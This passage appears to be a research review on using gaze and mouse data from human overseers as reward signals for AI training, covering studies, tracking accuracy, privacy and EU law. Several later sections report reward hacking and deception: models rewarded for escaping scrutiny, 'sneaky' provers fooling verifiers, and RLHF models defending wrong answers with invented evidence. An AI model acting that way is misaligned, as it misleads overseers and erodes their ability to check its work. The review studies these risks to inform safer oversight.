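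Arousal is harder to correct for because it comes from the reader, not the screen. Pupils widen when people are surprised, frustrated or interested, and debugging can involve all three. According to *Applicability of emotion recognition and induction methods*, Müller and Fritz found that pupil size was among the best predictors of both developers' emotions and whether they were making progress. They noted strong individual differences in both cases. A wide pupil could therefore mean that a programmer is frustrated or that she is delighted with a solution. This ambiguity does less harm in a help system than in a reward signal.

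Several indices are designed to remove the effect of lighting by measuring how fast the pupil changes size instead of how wide it is. Sandra Marshall's Index of Cognitive Activity uses a wavelet transform to separate the recording into slow and fast components, then counts the sharp, rapid changes per second. The reasoning is that a change in lighting mainly produces a large, slow movement, while mental effort produces small, quick ones. Duchowski and colleagues published a similar method, the Index of Pupillary Activity, in 2018. Their 2020 version compares slow with fast oscillations, and its value falls as mental load rises.

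These indices suit reading in changing light better than raw pupil size does, but eye movements can distort them. A reader moves her eyes about four times a second, and each movement changes the angle at which the camera sees the pupil. Unless software removes this effect first, it can look like mental effort. The tracker also has to sample fast enough to capture rapid changes in pupil size, and a webcam that records ten times a second is too slow. A rate of events per second only becomes reliable over several seconds, so these indices show less precisely than raw pupil size where in the code the reader struggled.

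*Pupillography as Indicator of Programmers' Mental Effort and Cognitive Overload* (Couceiro et al., 2019) compared programmers' pupil signals with their own ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The larger aim was to mark places in the code where an overloaded programmer might have made or missed a bug, so that others could test them more thoroughly. This is a sensible use because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing. But agreement with a questionnaire shows only that the pupil signal reflects how hard the work felt. An overseer would need to know whether the marked lines contain more bugs.

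Pupil size seems better at showing when a programmer struggles than where. This is consistent with the results of Golrang and Sharma, who used pupil size to decide when to show a hint and gaze direction to choose which one. None of the three 2026 studies in this section used pupil size, so they don't show how well it would work with newer tools and tasks.

### Reading code that a model wrote

Most of these experiments used code written by people, or didn't consider where the code came from. Someone overseeing a model knows that the model wrote the code, which may affect how she reads it. Al Madi (2022) tested this with 21 people in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*. Code produced with GitHub Copilot was about as complex and readable as code written by human pairs, but programmers paid significantly less visual attention to it. Al Madi warned that programmers may trust such code too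 readily.

If so, a lack of long looks would mean something different for model-written code. A reward model trained on recordings of people reading human code might learn that short looks indicate clarity. If it were then applied to an AI system's output, it would reward that output because overseers check it less carefully, and the reward would be largest where they trust the system most.

Tang and colleagues (2024) found that knowing the code's origin can also have the opposite effect. They asked 28 people to check and repair Copilot's code in three software projects, and told only half of them that a model had written it. The others often did not recognise its origin. Those who were told searched more and performed better, but also reported a higher workload.

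The two results are compatible, because Tang and colleagues had asked people to look for mistakes. People may be glad to trust the model when they want to finish a program, but more suspicious of it when their job is to find errors. The size of the effect is uncertain, since there were only 28 participants and the two groups contained different people. But the result complicates any plan to reward low effort, because the group that worked harder also did better. A system trained to reduce workload could do so by making its code look human-written.

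There is some further evidence that people read a model's suggestions differently. Burelli and colleagues cite Welter and colleagues (2025), who found that developers accept AI suggestions with less scrutiny than suggestions from human partners. They also cite Mozannar and colleagues (2024), who found that programmers still spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions. Gaze recorded during this time would be closer to the overseer's situation than gaze recorded in sessions where people wrote most of the code themselves.

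Chatbots display code gradually, which also makes fixations harder to interpret. Su and colleagues told participants that the study was about AI-generated code, and showed one word or symbol every 200 to 340 ms so that people could follow it. Current models can produce about 100 tokens a second. In interviews, 60% of the participants said they usually wait for the code to be complete before reading it, and some switch to another window in the meantime. Fixations from the first few seconds may therefore reflect the moving text, or a reader who is waiting for it to stop. A system could discard these fixations, but it would also lose data from readers who follow the code as it appears.

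Researchers could plant bugs in some model-written code to find out whether overseers look at it only briefly because it is clear or because they trust it. If overseers read a section quickly and still notice the bug, the section was probably easy to read. If they read it just as quickly and miss the bug, their eye movements would look the same, and researchers could tell only from the missed bug that they had not really checked the code.

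## What recorded gaze adds to text and mouse movement

A reward model has to predict which answer a reader prefers, and even a perfect measurement of reading effort wouldn't be enough to do so. People read slowly when a text confuses them but also when it interests them, and the two cases call for opposite rewards. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded people while they compared AI outputs. These studies help show which cause dominates, and give some idea of whether gaze adds information beyond the text, which the reward model already has, and mouse movement, which any web page can record.

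### Slower reading of rejected answers

Several GazeReward researchers later recorded real readers. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people prompts from OASST1 for *OASST-ETC Dataset*, each with two answers that the collection's volunteers had ranked far apart. Each person judged about 30 pairs, reading and rating each answer in turn before choosing between them.

People read the preferred answers faster. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Negative values mean people looked less at the preferred answer.

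| Measure per word | Recorded gaze, 326 pairs | Recorded gaze, 107 pairs read by three people | Synthetic gaze, 322 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| First fixation duration | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Number of fixations | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.06 (not significant) |

These effects are small. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.20 has the right sign in Φ(0.20) = 58% of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Always picking the answer that people read faster per word would therefore be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that accuracy is raised by averaging across readers, since 24 people reading 30 pairs each produce 720 readings, or about 2.2 for each of the 326 pairs. For the pairs that three people read, accuracy is about 60%. A company with one user per answer should expect less than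 58%.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested whether one group's eye movements predict another group's preferences. They kept the labels from OASST1, and their own readers agreed with those labels only 58% of the time. Gaze might better predict the readers' own choices, which is what a company would want from it.

Answer length, which can be measured without an eye tracker, probably predicted which answer was preferred better than gaze did. The preferred answers were longer, with an effect size of 3.37, but this figure comes from each reader's average over about 30 pairs. Dividing it by √30 gives an effect size of roughly 0.6 for a single pair. By this estimate, always picking the longer answer would identify the preferred one about 73% of the time.

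Answer length might also explain part of the gaze result. People tend to skip more words towards the end of a long answer, which lowers the number of fixations per word without making any word easier. This should affect total reading time less, because the reported averages seem to cover only the words that people fixated. The preferred answers also had slightly longer words, which normally slow readers down, so word length can't explain why people read these answers faster.

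The synthetic gaze, which depends only on the text, reproduced the whole difference in first fixations and more than half of the difference in total reading time, but hardly any of the difference in the number of fixations. The number of fixations is therefore the best candidate for information that only a real reader can provide, but it is also the measure that skimming affects most.

### Longer looks at chosen images

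With images, people looked longer at the option they preferred. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images. Both images were on the screen at once, below or beside the prompt. People looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13 seconds. They also looked back at the chosen image more often.

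A logistic regression using these and similar measures predicted the choice in 68% of trials. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested it on people who weren't in its training data, which is the right test for a system that new users will use. Accuracy rose to 75% when the model's inputs also included which image the person had looked at last.

It is doubtful whether the last fixation should count as a prediction, though, because people usually look at the image they are about to choose. The last fixation alone matched their choice 76% of the time, but it partly records a decision they have already made, and the key press that follows records that decision without error.

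Leaving out the last fixation may not fully remove this problem. In the last second before the key press, the share of looking time on the chosen image rose from about 50% to about 80%. If it rose steadily, the chosen image received about 0.65 seconds and the other image about 0.35, a difference of 0.3 seconds. Some of that second went to eye movements and the prompt, so the real difference was smaller. But the difference over the whole trial, which lasted 11 seconds on average, was only 0.17 seconds, so the last second could account for all of it.

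Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial, but to show this they would have to cut the last second from the recordings and retrain the model. OASST-ETC avoids this problem because its readers saw one answer at a time, so they couldn't look from the rejected answer to the chosen one as they decided.

### Difficulty and interest

The reading study and the image study seem to contradict each other because one measured time per word and the other measured total time. For example, someone might read a good answer of 66 words at 0.25 seconds per word and a bad answer of 50 words at 0.27 seconds per word. The good answer would take longer in total, 16.5 seconds compared with 13.5, even though the reader spent less time on each word.

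Total reading time depends on an answer's length and how much of it people want to read, so it reflects interest more than difficulty. Time per word is closer to a measure of difficulty. A reward model can learn from both, but a designer who decides in advance whether long looks are good or bad has to choose between them.

Both patterns appear in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which tracked mouse movement instead of gaze. The study blurred the text on the screen so that people had to move the mouse over it to read. Three hundred people judged 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people per pair. They went back to the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%. They also skipped more words in the rejected answers (21.7 against 15.6), mostly near the end.

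Slower reading was also associated with disagreement between raters. Pairs who disagreed had spent 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for pairs who agreed. They had also gone back and forth between the two answers more often, whereas going back to a single answer was more common among raters who agreed. A reward model that only counts returns to earlier text would therefore combine signs of care with signs of indecision.

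In the image study, people also switched between the options more often when they reported low confidence (0.38 times per second) than when they reported high confidence (0.31 times per second). The number of switches distinguished confident from less confident choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing "less confident".

This may be the most useful result of the four studies for training. A preference label normally counts the same whether the rater was certain or almost guessing, and gaze could help developers give doubtful labels less weight without having to decide whether a long look is good or bad. But the participants reported their confidence by pressing one key, which is much cheaper than recording gaze. Gaze would have to add something to that answer, perhaps by showing when people overstate their confidence.

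### Gaze beside the mouse

The best evidence on what gaze adds comes from Chang and colleagues, because their dataset, IFLLM, contains gaze and mouse movement from the same people. Fifty-nine crowd workers asked chatbots about topics they had chosen from a list. In the main task, they saw answers from two language models side by side and marked the one they preferred, producing 695 labelled pairs.

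Chang and colleagues turned each recording into numbers such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point the person reached. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the 50 most useful numbers. The crowd workers' choices were hard to predict because most workers didn't know the topics well and the answers rarely had obvious mistakes. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the text, predicted only 53% of the choices correctly.

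| Model and information | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, text only | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT, text, mouse and gaze | 59.0% |
| Random forest, mouse and gaze | 64.2% |
| Random forest, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest, without mouse | 60.9% |
| Random forest, all measures before selection | 60.7% |

Removing gaze from the random forest lowers its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about ten of the 695 pairs. Removing mouse movement lowers it by 3.3 points, or about 23 pairs. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The differences between versions are somewhat more precise than that because all versions are tested on the same pairs, but the contribution of gaze could easily be zero.

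The rise from 55% to 64% that Chang and colleagues emphasise is also hard to interpret, because both the model and its input changed. ModernBERT, a language model, had to learn from a few hundred long texts, while the random forest received a short list of numbers. When ModernBERT received the same numbers as well as the text, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points. The obvious baseline would be a random forest given only the lengths of the question and the answers. Without it, it is unclear how much of the 64% comes from observing the user.

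A more serious problem is how Chang and colleagues chose the 50 measures. They trained a random forest on all 695 pairs and kept the measures that contributed most to its predictions before dividing the pairs into training and test sets. Among well over a hundred candidates, some will match people's preferences by chance, including those in the test set, and selecting them in advance inflates the test accuracy. The selection raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, more than twice the gain from gaze. Some of that increase may be real, since dropping useless measures helps a model with little data. Repeating the selection within each training set would show how much.

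The recordings may also contain traces of the decision itself, as in the image study. Chang and colleagues excluded from some measures the periods when they estimated people were marking a preference or typing. Other measures cover the entire time on the page, so moving the mouse towards the preferred answer while rating it could count as implicit feedback.

The mouse does so well because people have to scroll through a long answer, which shows how far they have got. In the recordings, mouse and gaze correlate strongly for medium and long answers but weakly for short ones, where the random forest relies more on gaze. If gaze is useful in a chatbot, it is probably for answers that fit on the screen.

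Most chatbots show only one answer, however, and the signals were much weaker in that setting. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict the score from 1 to 5 that people gave a single answer, gaze, mouse movement and length together explained about 5% of the variation. The task was harder because the crowd workers differed in how generously they scored and rarely changed their scores within a session, but a company would have the same difficulty with its users.

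### From predictions to better answers

Chang and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the better answer in every pair and trained eight small language models with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini compared the models' answers from before and after DPO and scored each from 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| The crowd workers' own choices | 0.108 |
| ModernBERT, text only | 0.122 |
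| Random forest, mouse and gaze | 0.189 |
| Random forest, without gaze | 0.345 |
| Random forest, without mouse | 0.111 |

The version without gaze produced the best models by far. The 64% accuracy reported in the abstract comes from the version with gaze, but the near tripling of the improvement comes from the version without it. Adding gaze to the mouse data made the predictions slightly better and the resulting models worse. Chang and colleagues suspect that the random forest fitted noise in the gaze data, particularly for longer answers.

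At most, the experiment suggests that webcam gaze didn't help once mouse movement was available. It isn't strong evidence that gaze does harm, because the difference between the two versions is about twice its standard error and varies in direction across models. Gaze reduced the gain in five of the eight language models and slightly increased it in the other three.

In the first row of the table, the random forest without gaze was trained to predict the crowd workers' choices and got 63% of them right. Strangely, its predictions improved the models three times as much as the choices themselves did, so better knowledge of people's preferences can't fully explain the larger improvement.

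Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. The random forest gives a confidence score with each prediction, and their version of DPO gives more weight to predictions with higher scores. The workers' choices had no scores and went through ordinary DPO. The predictions may also have been less affected by careless choices. Shorter answers don't explain the result, because the version without mouse data produced answers of almost the same length and gained only 0.111. The comparison would have been fairer if the workers had rated their confidence and the same training method had been used throughout.

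The scores deserve some caution because they came from a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Chang and colleagues checked the scores with human raters on 30 prompts, using one of the eight models. The raters found the answers better after DPO with mouse and gaze in 37% of cases and worse in 15%. After DPO with text only, they found them better in 25% and worse in 32%. This supports the use of implicit feedback, but GPT-4.1 mini gave the two versions the same average gain on these prompts, so its scores did not reflect the difference that the raters noticed. The raters did not judge the version with mouse data but no gaze, so the finding that gaze made results worse rests entirely on the language model's scores.

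### What a webcam can locate

Poor recordings may be the main reason gaze added so little. Researchers usually give an eye tracker's error as an angle, and the error on the screen is the viewing distance times the tangent of that angle. The laboratory tracker in the image study had an average error of 0.76 degrees. At 60 cm, this is 60 × tan(0.76°) = 0.8 cm, which hardly matters for a large image. An error of 4 degrees would be 4.2 cm, or seven lines of text if the lines are 0.6 cm apart, although some of the error is usually horizontal.

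IFLLM used WebGazer, free software that estimates gaze from an ordinary webcam, and WebGazer's real error is about this large. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (Belopolsky and Perdreau, 2026) tested it online with 101 people who used their own computers. The average error was 4.51 cm just after calibration, 5.62 cm in a second test with dots that didn't pulsate, and 6.18 cm after a three-minute game in which people moved their heads. A new commercial tracker, Chiasm, had errors of 2.18, 3.01 and 3.62 cm in the same tests.

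Belopolsky and Perdreau own shares in the company that makes Chiasm, and the company paid for the study, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. But their figures for WebGazer are believable because others have found similar ones. *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* (2023) cites an average error of 4.17 degrees relative to a low-cost commercial tracker. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reports a median error of 3.72 degrees in a national sample and 0.76 degrees in the laboratory. That study measured error as the distance between each person's average gaze and everyone else's on the same image, so its figures include real differences in where people look.

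Webcam gaze estimates are off by 4 to 6 cm, which is usually accurate enough to show which of two side-by-side answers somebody is reading, except near the gap between them, but not which line they are on. Chang and colleagues used large type and wide line spacing to reduce the problem, but many of their measures depend on the exact character a person was looking at, so those measures are probably very noisy. A good tracker might therefore add more to mouse data than IFLLM suggests, but no study has yet recorded laboratory-quality gaze and ordinary mouse movement on the same chatbot answers.

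Even with better hardware, researchers sometimes have to guess which line a person was reading. In OASST-ETC, some fixations seemed to fall on the wrong line. If the word nearest a fixation was on a different line from the previous fixation and further to the right, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues moved the fixation back to the previous fixation's line. This is sensible for somebody who reads steadily from left to right. But if the programmer jumps from the start of line fifteen to the end of line eleven, the rule would record that she stayed on line fifteen, erasing the kind of movement that an overseer's recording is supposed to capture.

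Mouse tracking over blurred text, as de Langis and colleagues used it, avoids these errors because the software records which words are visible. It costs little and works online, but it changes how people read. In a pilot study, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking, and seven of them complained, mainly because it slowed them down. Paid raters may tolerate that, but users would soon leave a chatbot that blurred its answers.

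### People whose eyes are hard to track

Researchers often discard people whose recordings are poor. OASST-ETC excluded two of its 26 participants for this reason. Chang and colleagues removed 24 of 83 workers after checking both their recordings and their written summaries, but those 24 had done only 9.4% of the tasks. Belopolsky and Perdreau describe another webcam study in which only 65 of 118 participants were included in the analysis.

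The people who drop out are unlikely to be a random sample. With Chiasm, errors after the game averaged 4.95 cm for people with glasses and 3.73 cm for people without. Accuracy was also worse for people whose eyes were less open in the camera image and for those who used an external monitor rather than a laptop screen. Region and age made no clear difference. Many programmers wear glasses and use an external monitor, so overseers may be harder to track than the average participant.

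If a company trained only on the recordings that pass its quality checks, people with glasses would have less influence on the model. The company might not notice, since discarding a recording doesn't prompt anyone to complain. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review of webcam eye tracking with crowd workers, found that few studies examine data quality for individual participants.

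### Identification and consent

Gaze also carries information about who is reading. Burelli and colleagues found large differences between people in the number of fixations. These differences are a problem for a reward model, but they could help somebody recognise a person across recordings. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues published raw gaze data, including pupil size, and describe it as "unlinkable to individual participants". Removing names makes linking harder but can't rule it out, because somebody with a second recording of the same person could compare the two. De Langis and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge a risk of identification even for mouse movement.

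Developers can reduce the risk by storing less. Chang and colleagues kept only the estimated gaze positions, not the video, and anonymized the worker IDs before releasing the data. A company could go further and keep only a few totals per answer, such as the time spent on it. It would lose very little, because a webcam reveals little about individual lines.

*Webcam Eye Tracking* (2022) reports high acceptance of the camera among its remote participants. But they had agreed to join a study that needed a webcam, and people who dislike the idea would mostly have stayed away. Chang and colleagues worry that their research could encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent. Gaze is easier to protect from this, because a browser needs the user's permission to turn on the camera, while a web page can record mouse movements without it.

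### Mental effort under EU law

An overseer at work is less free to refuse, and EU law takes this into account. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to employers who use such systems, and to virtual as well as physical workplaces. The ban could therefore also protect paid raters who work from home.

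The ban applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Act defines such data more broadly than the EU's data protection law does, because the data needn't identify anybody. The definition covers physical and behavioural characteristics, which probably include gaze and pupil size. Using mouse movement instead may not avoid the ban, since HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines also cover emotions inferred from keystrokes. Inferring emotions from written text is allowed, so the ban doesn't restrict an ordinary reward model.

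It is unclear whether mental effort counts as an emotion under the Act. The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger and surprise, and it excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Finding a line of code hard to understand doesn't fit well into either group. EPALE, an EU platform for adult education, lists eye tracking as a permitted way to detect cheating in online exams if it doesn't infer emotions. By the same logic, software that only records which lines took the programmer longest should be allowed.

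Other passages support a stricter reading. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of what the ban covers, and advises interpreting "emotion" broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the medical exception doesn't extend to monitoring stress or burnout. A help system that uses a programmer's pupils to detect overload comes close to monitoring stress.

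A reward model that predicts preferences may carry more legal risk than one that finds difficult lines. The Act's list of emotions includes satisfaction, and the guidelines treat attitudes like emotions. Predicting from an employee's eyes that she is pleased with an answer seems much closer to inferring satisfaction than recording that she read line eleven three times does. A company couldn't avoid this by collecting the data under the safety exception and reusing it for training, because the guidelines forbid using such data for any other purpose.

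The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The ban doesn't apply outside work and education, but the Act classifies emotion recognition there as high-risk, which brings other obligations. A company that wants to train on its overseers' gaze would be safest recording where they had trouble reading, inferring nothing about how they felt, and asking them which answer they preferred.

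## Is output that is easy to read better output?

Code that is easy to read isn't always good, and good code isn't always easy to read, even when the code doesn't come from a model trained on gaze. Four ways of checking for a leap year in Python illustrate this. A leap year is divisible by 4, but a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. Python's `%` operator gives the remainder of a division.

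| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | `calendar.isleap(year)` | `year % 4 == 0` |
| Hard to read | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | `not (year % 4 or year % 100 and year % 400)` |

The dangerous expression is `year % 4 == 0`. Programmers can read it at a glance, it matches the rule most people remember, and it works for every year from 1901 to 2099. It is wrong for only three years in each 400-year cycle of leap years. The expression with the double negative is wrong for 99, but it does less harm because it fails for 2024, and almost any test would expose it.

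A reward for easy reading would rank `year % 4 == 0` above the full leap-year rule, even though the shorter test is wrong for years such as 1900. The full rule takes longer to read because the calendar is complicated, so the model would lose points for difficulty that comes from the problem. It could avoid this by calling `calendar.isleap`, an existing, tested function, but most of what people ask a model to write has no such function.

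Sometimes output is hard to read because it is badly written. The expression `not (year % 4 or not year % 100 and year % 400)` is correct for every year, but it is much harder to follow than the full rule, and it differs by a single `not` from the wrong version in the table. A reward for easy reading would correctly penalise it.

### Can eye movements show that a reader has understood?

This ambiguity would matter less if we could tell from a programmer's gaze whether she has understood a line or only thinks she has. Researchers have tested something similar with prose, by using readers' eye movements to predict how well they answer comprehension questions.

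In *Towards predicting reading comprehension from gaze behavior* (2020), Ahn, Kelton and colleagues recorded 95 people reading four passages from the SAT, an American university admission test. A neural network used pupil size and the position and length of fixations to predict how well each person had understood. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline that ignores gaze. It did about as well on new passages (64%), but its accuracy with new readers fell to 41%, below the baseline, apparently because it had learned the habits of particular people.

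The study also lacked a comparison with the text alone, which matters because some questions are harder than others. Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*. They used the OneStop recordings of newspaper readers and tried to predict each of 19,440 answers separately. Since 81% of the answers in ordinary reading were correct, a model could score 81% by always predicting a correct answer. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect ones, which is 50% for such a model. The table gives their results for ordinary reading.

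| Information | New readers | New texts | Both new | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63.1% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Gaze only (Ahn and colleagues' network) | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.9% | 51.1% |
| Gaze only (averages such as reading speed) | 50.8% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Text and gaze (best model overall) | 64.1% | 54.8% | 53.8% | 59.2% |

The text-only model does well with new readers because it was trained on other people's answers to the same questions. Gaze adds a statistically significant one percentage point for new readers but nothing for new texts. The results for new texts are the relevant ones for a reward model, since nearly every answer a chatbot writes is new. For the half of participants who saw each question in advance, the best model with gaze reached 58.0%, compared with 57.1% for text alone.

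Gaze was more useful for predicting which of four answers a person would choose. On new texts, the text-only model was right 25.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the best model with gaze was right 29.4% of the time. So the recordings contain some information about what a reader understood from a passage, but an improvement of four percentage points is a weak basis for a reward.

The mistakes people made suggest why gaze does so poorly. In each question, one wrong option reflected a misunderstanding of the relevant part of the passage. In ordinary reading, people chose that option in 1,000 of their 1,828 wrong answers, which Shubi and colleagues treat as a sign that the reader had found the right information but misunderstood it. A programmer who looks straight at `year % 4 == 0` and accepts it makes a similar mistake, and a record of where she looked won't reveal it.

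Later results are no more encouraging. *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is a common benchmark for predictions from eye movements during reading. Its main measure for comprehension is the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. On the newspaper data, text alone reached 61.1%, the best model with gaze 62.9% and reading speed 49.6%. Reading speed was therefore no better than guessing, which fits Berzak and colleagues' finding about fast and slow readers.

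The results are more mixed in EyeBench's *SBSAT RC* table, which uses the recordings of Ahn and colleagues. For new readers, the text-only model scored 67.1%, higher than every model with gaze. For new texts, the best model with gaze scored 55.9%, while the text-only model scored 43.7%, which is below chance. The model with gaze did better there mainly because the text-only model did so badly. The collection has only 22 pages of text to learn from.

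The same benchmark suggests that eye movements reveal a good deal about who is reading but much less about how the reading went. Ahn and colleagues' network, which failed to predict comprehension, detected dyslexia with an AUROC of 83.4%. But when predicting how difficult readers found a text, the best models had an error of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for a constant guess.

In *LEXIC*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) built a network small enough to run on a phone. It combines fixations with the length and frequency of the words under them. On the newspaper data, it reached 52.9% accuracy for new texts and 55.4% for new readers. Without word length and frequency, both figures were about 52%. The extra accuracy for new readers may partly come from recognising the texts, because the network was trained on other people reading them.

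Proponents can point to better results with other measures of comprehension. *Eye Movements During Reading Can Predict Deep Comprehension* (2020) describes a model that used gaze to predict the quality of readers' explanations in their own words. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the actual quality, or about 15% of the variation, for readers whose data were not used to train it. *Using Eye Movements From a “Read‐Only” Task to Predict Text Comprehension* recorded 62 adults and found that eye movements helped to predict how much of a story they could recall.

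A single multiple-choice question is a crude test of understanding, so gaze may predict the results of a more demanding test better. But the relationship between gaze and comprehension also depends on which test is used. *Using Eye-Tracking Measures to Predict Reading Comprehension* gave 79 adults three standard comprehension tests, and each test produced a different statistical model. A company would have to calibrate its gaze measures against the kind of understanding it wants, and there is no standard test for code review.

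### Ease and belief

Easy reading might also make people less critical. Reber and Schwarz tested this in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in blue or red, which are easy to see on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. Students judged the easy-to-see statements true more often, but the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

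Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, found the effect again and compared it with the effect of repetition. People first read a set of trivia statements, then rated the truth of new statements and paraphrases of the earlier ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements had either high or low contrast with the background.

| Experiment | High contrast | Low contrast | Repeated content | New content |
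|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (132 people rating truth) | 4.36 | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.09 |
| 2 (102 people) | 4.32 | 4.08 | 4.61 | 3.79 |

Repetition had about four times the effect of contrast. The repeated statements used different words, so people were responding to familiar content, not a familiar appearance.

The effect of contrast on judged truth may not be real. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies and found no such effect, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. They then combined their results with earlier studies and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. This is mildly reassuring for a gaze reward, because an eye tracker would have recorded easier reading for the high-contrast statements, but people were no more likely to judge them true.

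There is stronger evidence that familiarity can mislead readers. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

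Most programmers have seen `year % 4 == 0` many times, so it may benefit from the same kind of familiarity. However, none of these experiments used code, and their participants usually had no way to check the statements, whereas a programmer can run a test. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker when people judge a statement's accuracy the first time they see it. An overseer looking for errors should be less vulnerable than a user who only wants the program to work. Programmers already seem to look less closely at code that a model wrote.

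### When extra effort pays

A reward for low effort could also remove difficulty that helps the reader. In a 2006 experiment, Roediger and Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. The students who reread it recalled more after five minutes (81% against 75%), but those who tested themselves recalled more after a week (56% against 42%). Robert Bjork calls difficulties that improve long-term learning "desirable difficulties". A system that compared the two methods by effort, or by recall after five minutes, would choose rereading, even though it led to worse recall after a week.

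For some years it seemed that a text could produce a similar benefit just by being hard to see. Alter and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students three maths problems whose obvious answers are wrong. The students made fewer mistakes when the problems were in a small, faint font. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) reported that ugly or faint fonts improved people's memory in the laboratory and students' results at a high school. On this evidence, a designer might have worried that rewarding an AI for easy-to-read text would make its readers careless.

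Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment on maths problems with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on how many problems people solved. The fonts slowed people down slightly, so they added effort but did not make people think more. A meta-analysis by Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) found no benefit of hard-to-read text for memory either.

Small type and poor contrast are therefore safe to remove. Gaze data could help find them, but a designer can also find them by looking at the page. The effort that helps is effort spent on the content, such as predicting what a function will return before running it. An overseer who does this would probably look at the code for longer, so a reward for easy reading would penalize the model.

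### Training for output that people can check

None of this is a reason to prefer obscure output. Overseers have limited time, and clear work is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models for this directly. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution to a maths problem is correct.
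2. A "helpful" model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" model learns to write incorrect solutions that fool the verifier, which then trains on them.

A solution that a weak verifier can follow should also be easier for a person in a hurry to follow, and as training continued, people with limited time did become more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky model's solutions, so the same training can produce wrong answers that are harder to catch.

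The method is safer than a reward for easy reading because the reward depends on correctness as well as on the verifier, so the helpful model gets no reward for a wrong solution that reads well. The method requires problems with known answers, which developers have for school mathematics but not for most of the work they want people to oversee.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes what can happen when the reward depends on approval instead. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, with rewards that stood in for human evaluators' judgement. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people with a few minutes per item accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

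A gaze-based penalty for reading difficulty might have caught some of the trained model's bad programs but would have encouraged the bad arguments. On the questions, the model learned to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments and cherry-picked or invented evidence, which probably made those answers pleasant to read. On the programming task, its code became less readable and its errors harder to find.

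Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward. They rewarded the question-answering model only for correct answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. The reward did not depend on how well the question-answering model explained its answers, and evaluators often marked them "unsure". Rewarding correctness alone therefore leaves some correct outputs unconvincing, a problem that clearer writing could solve.

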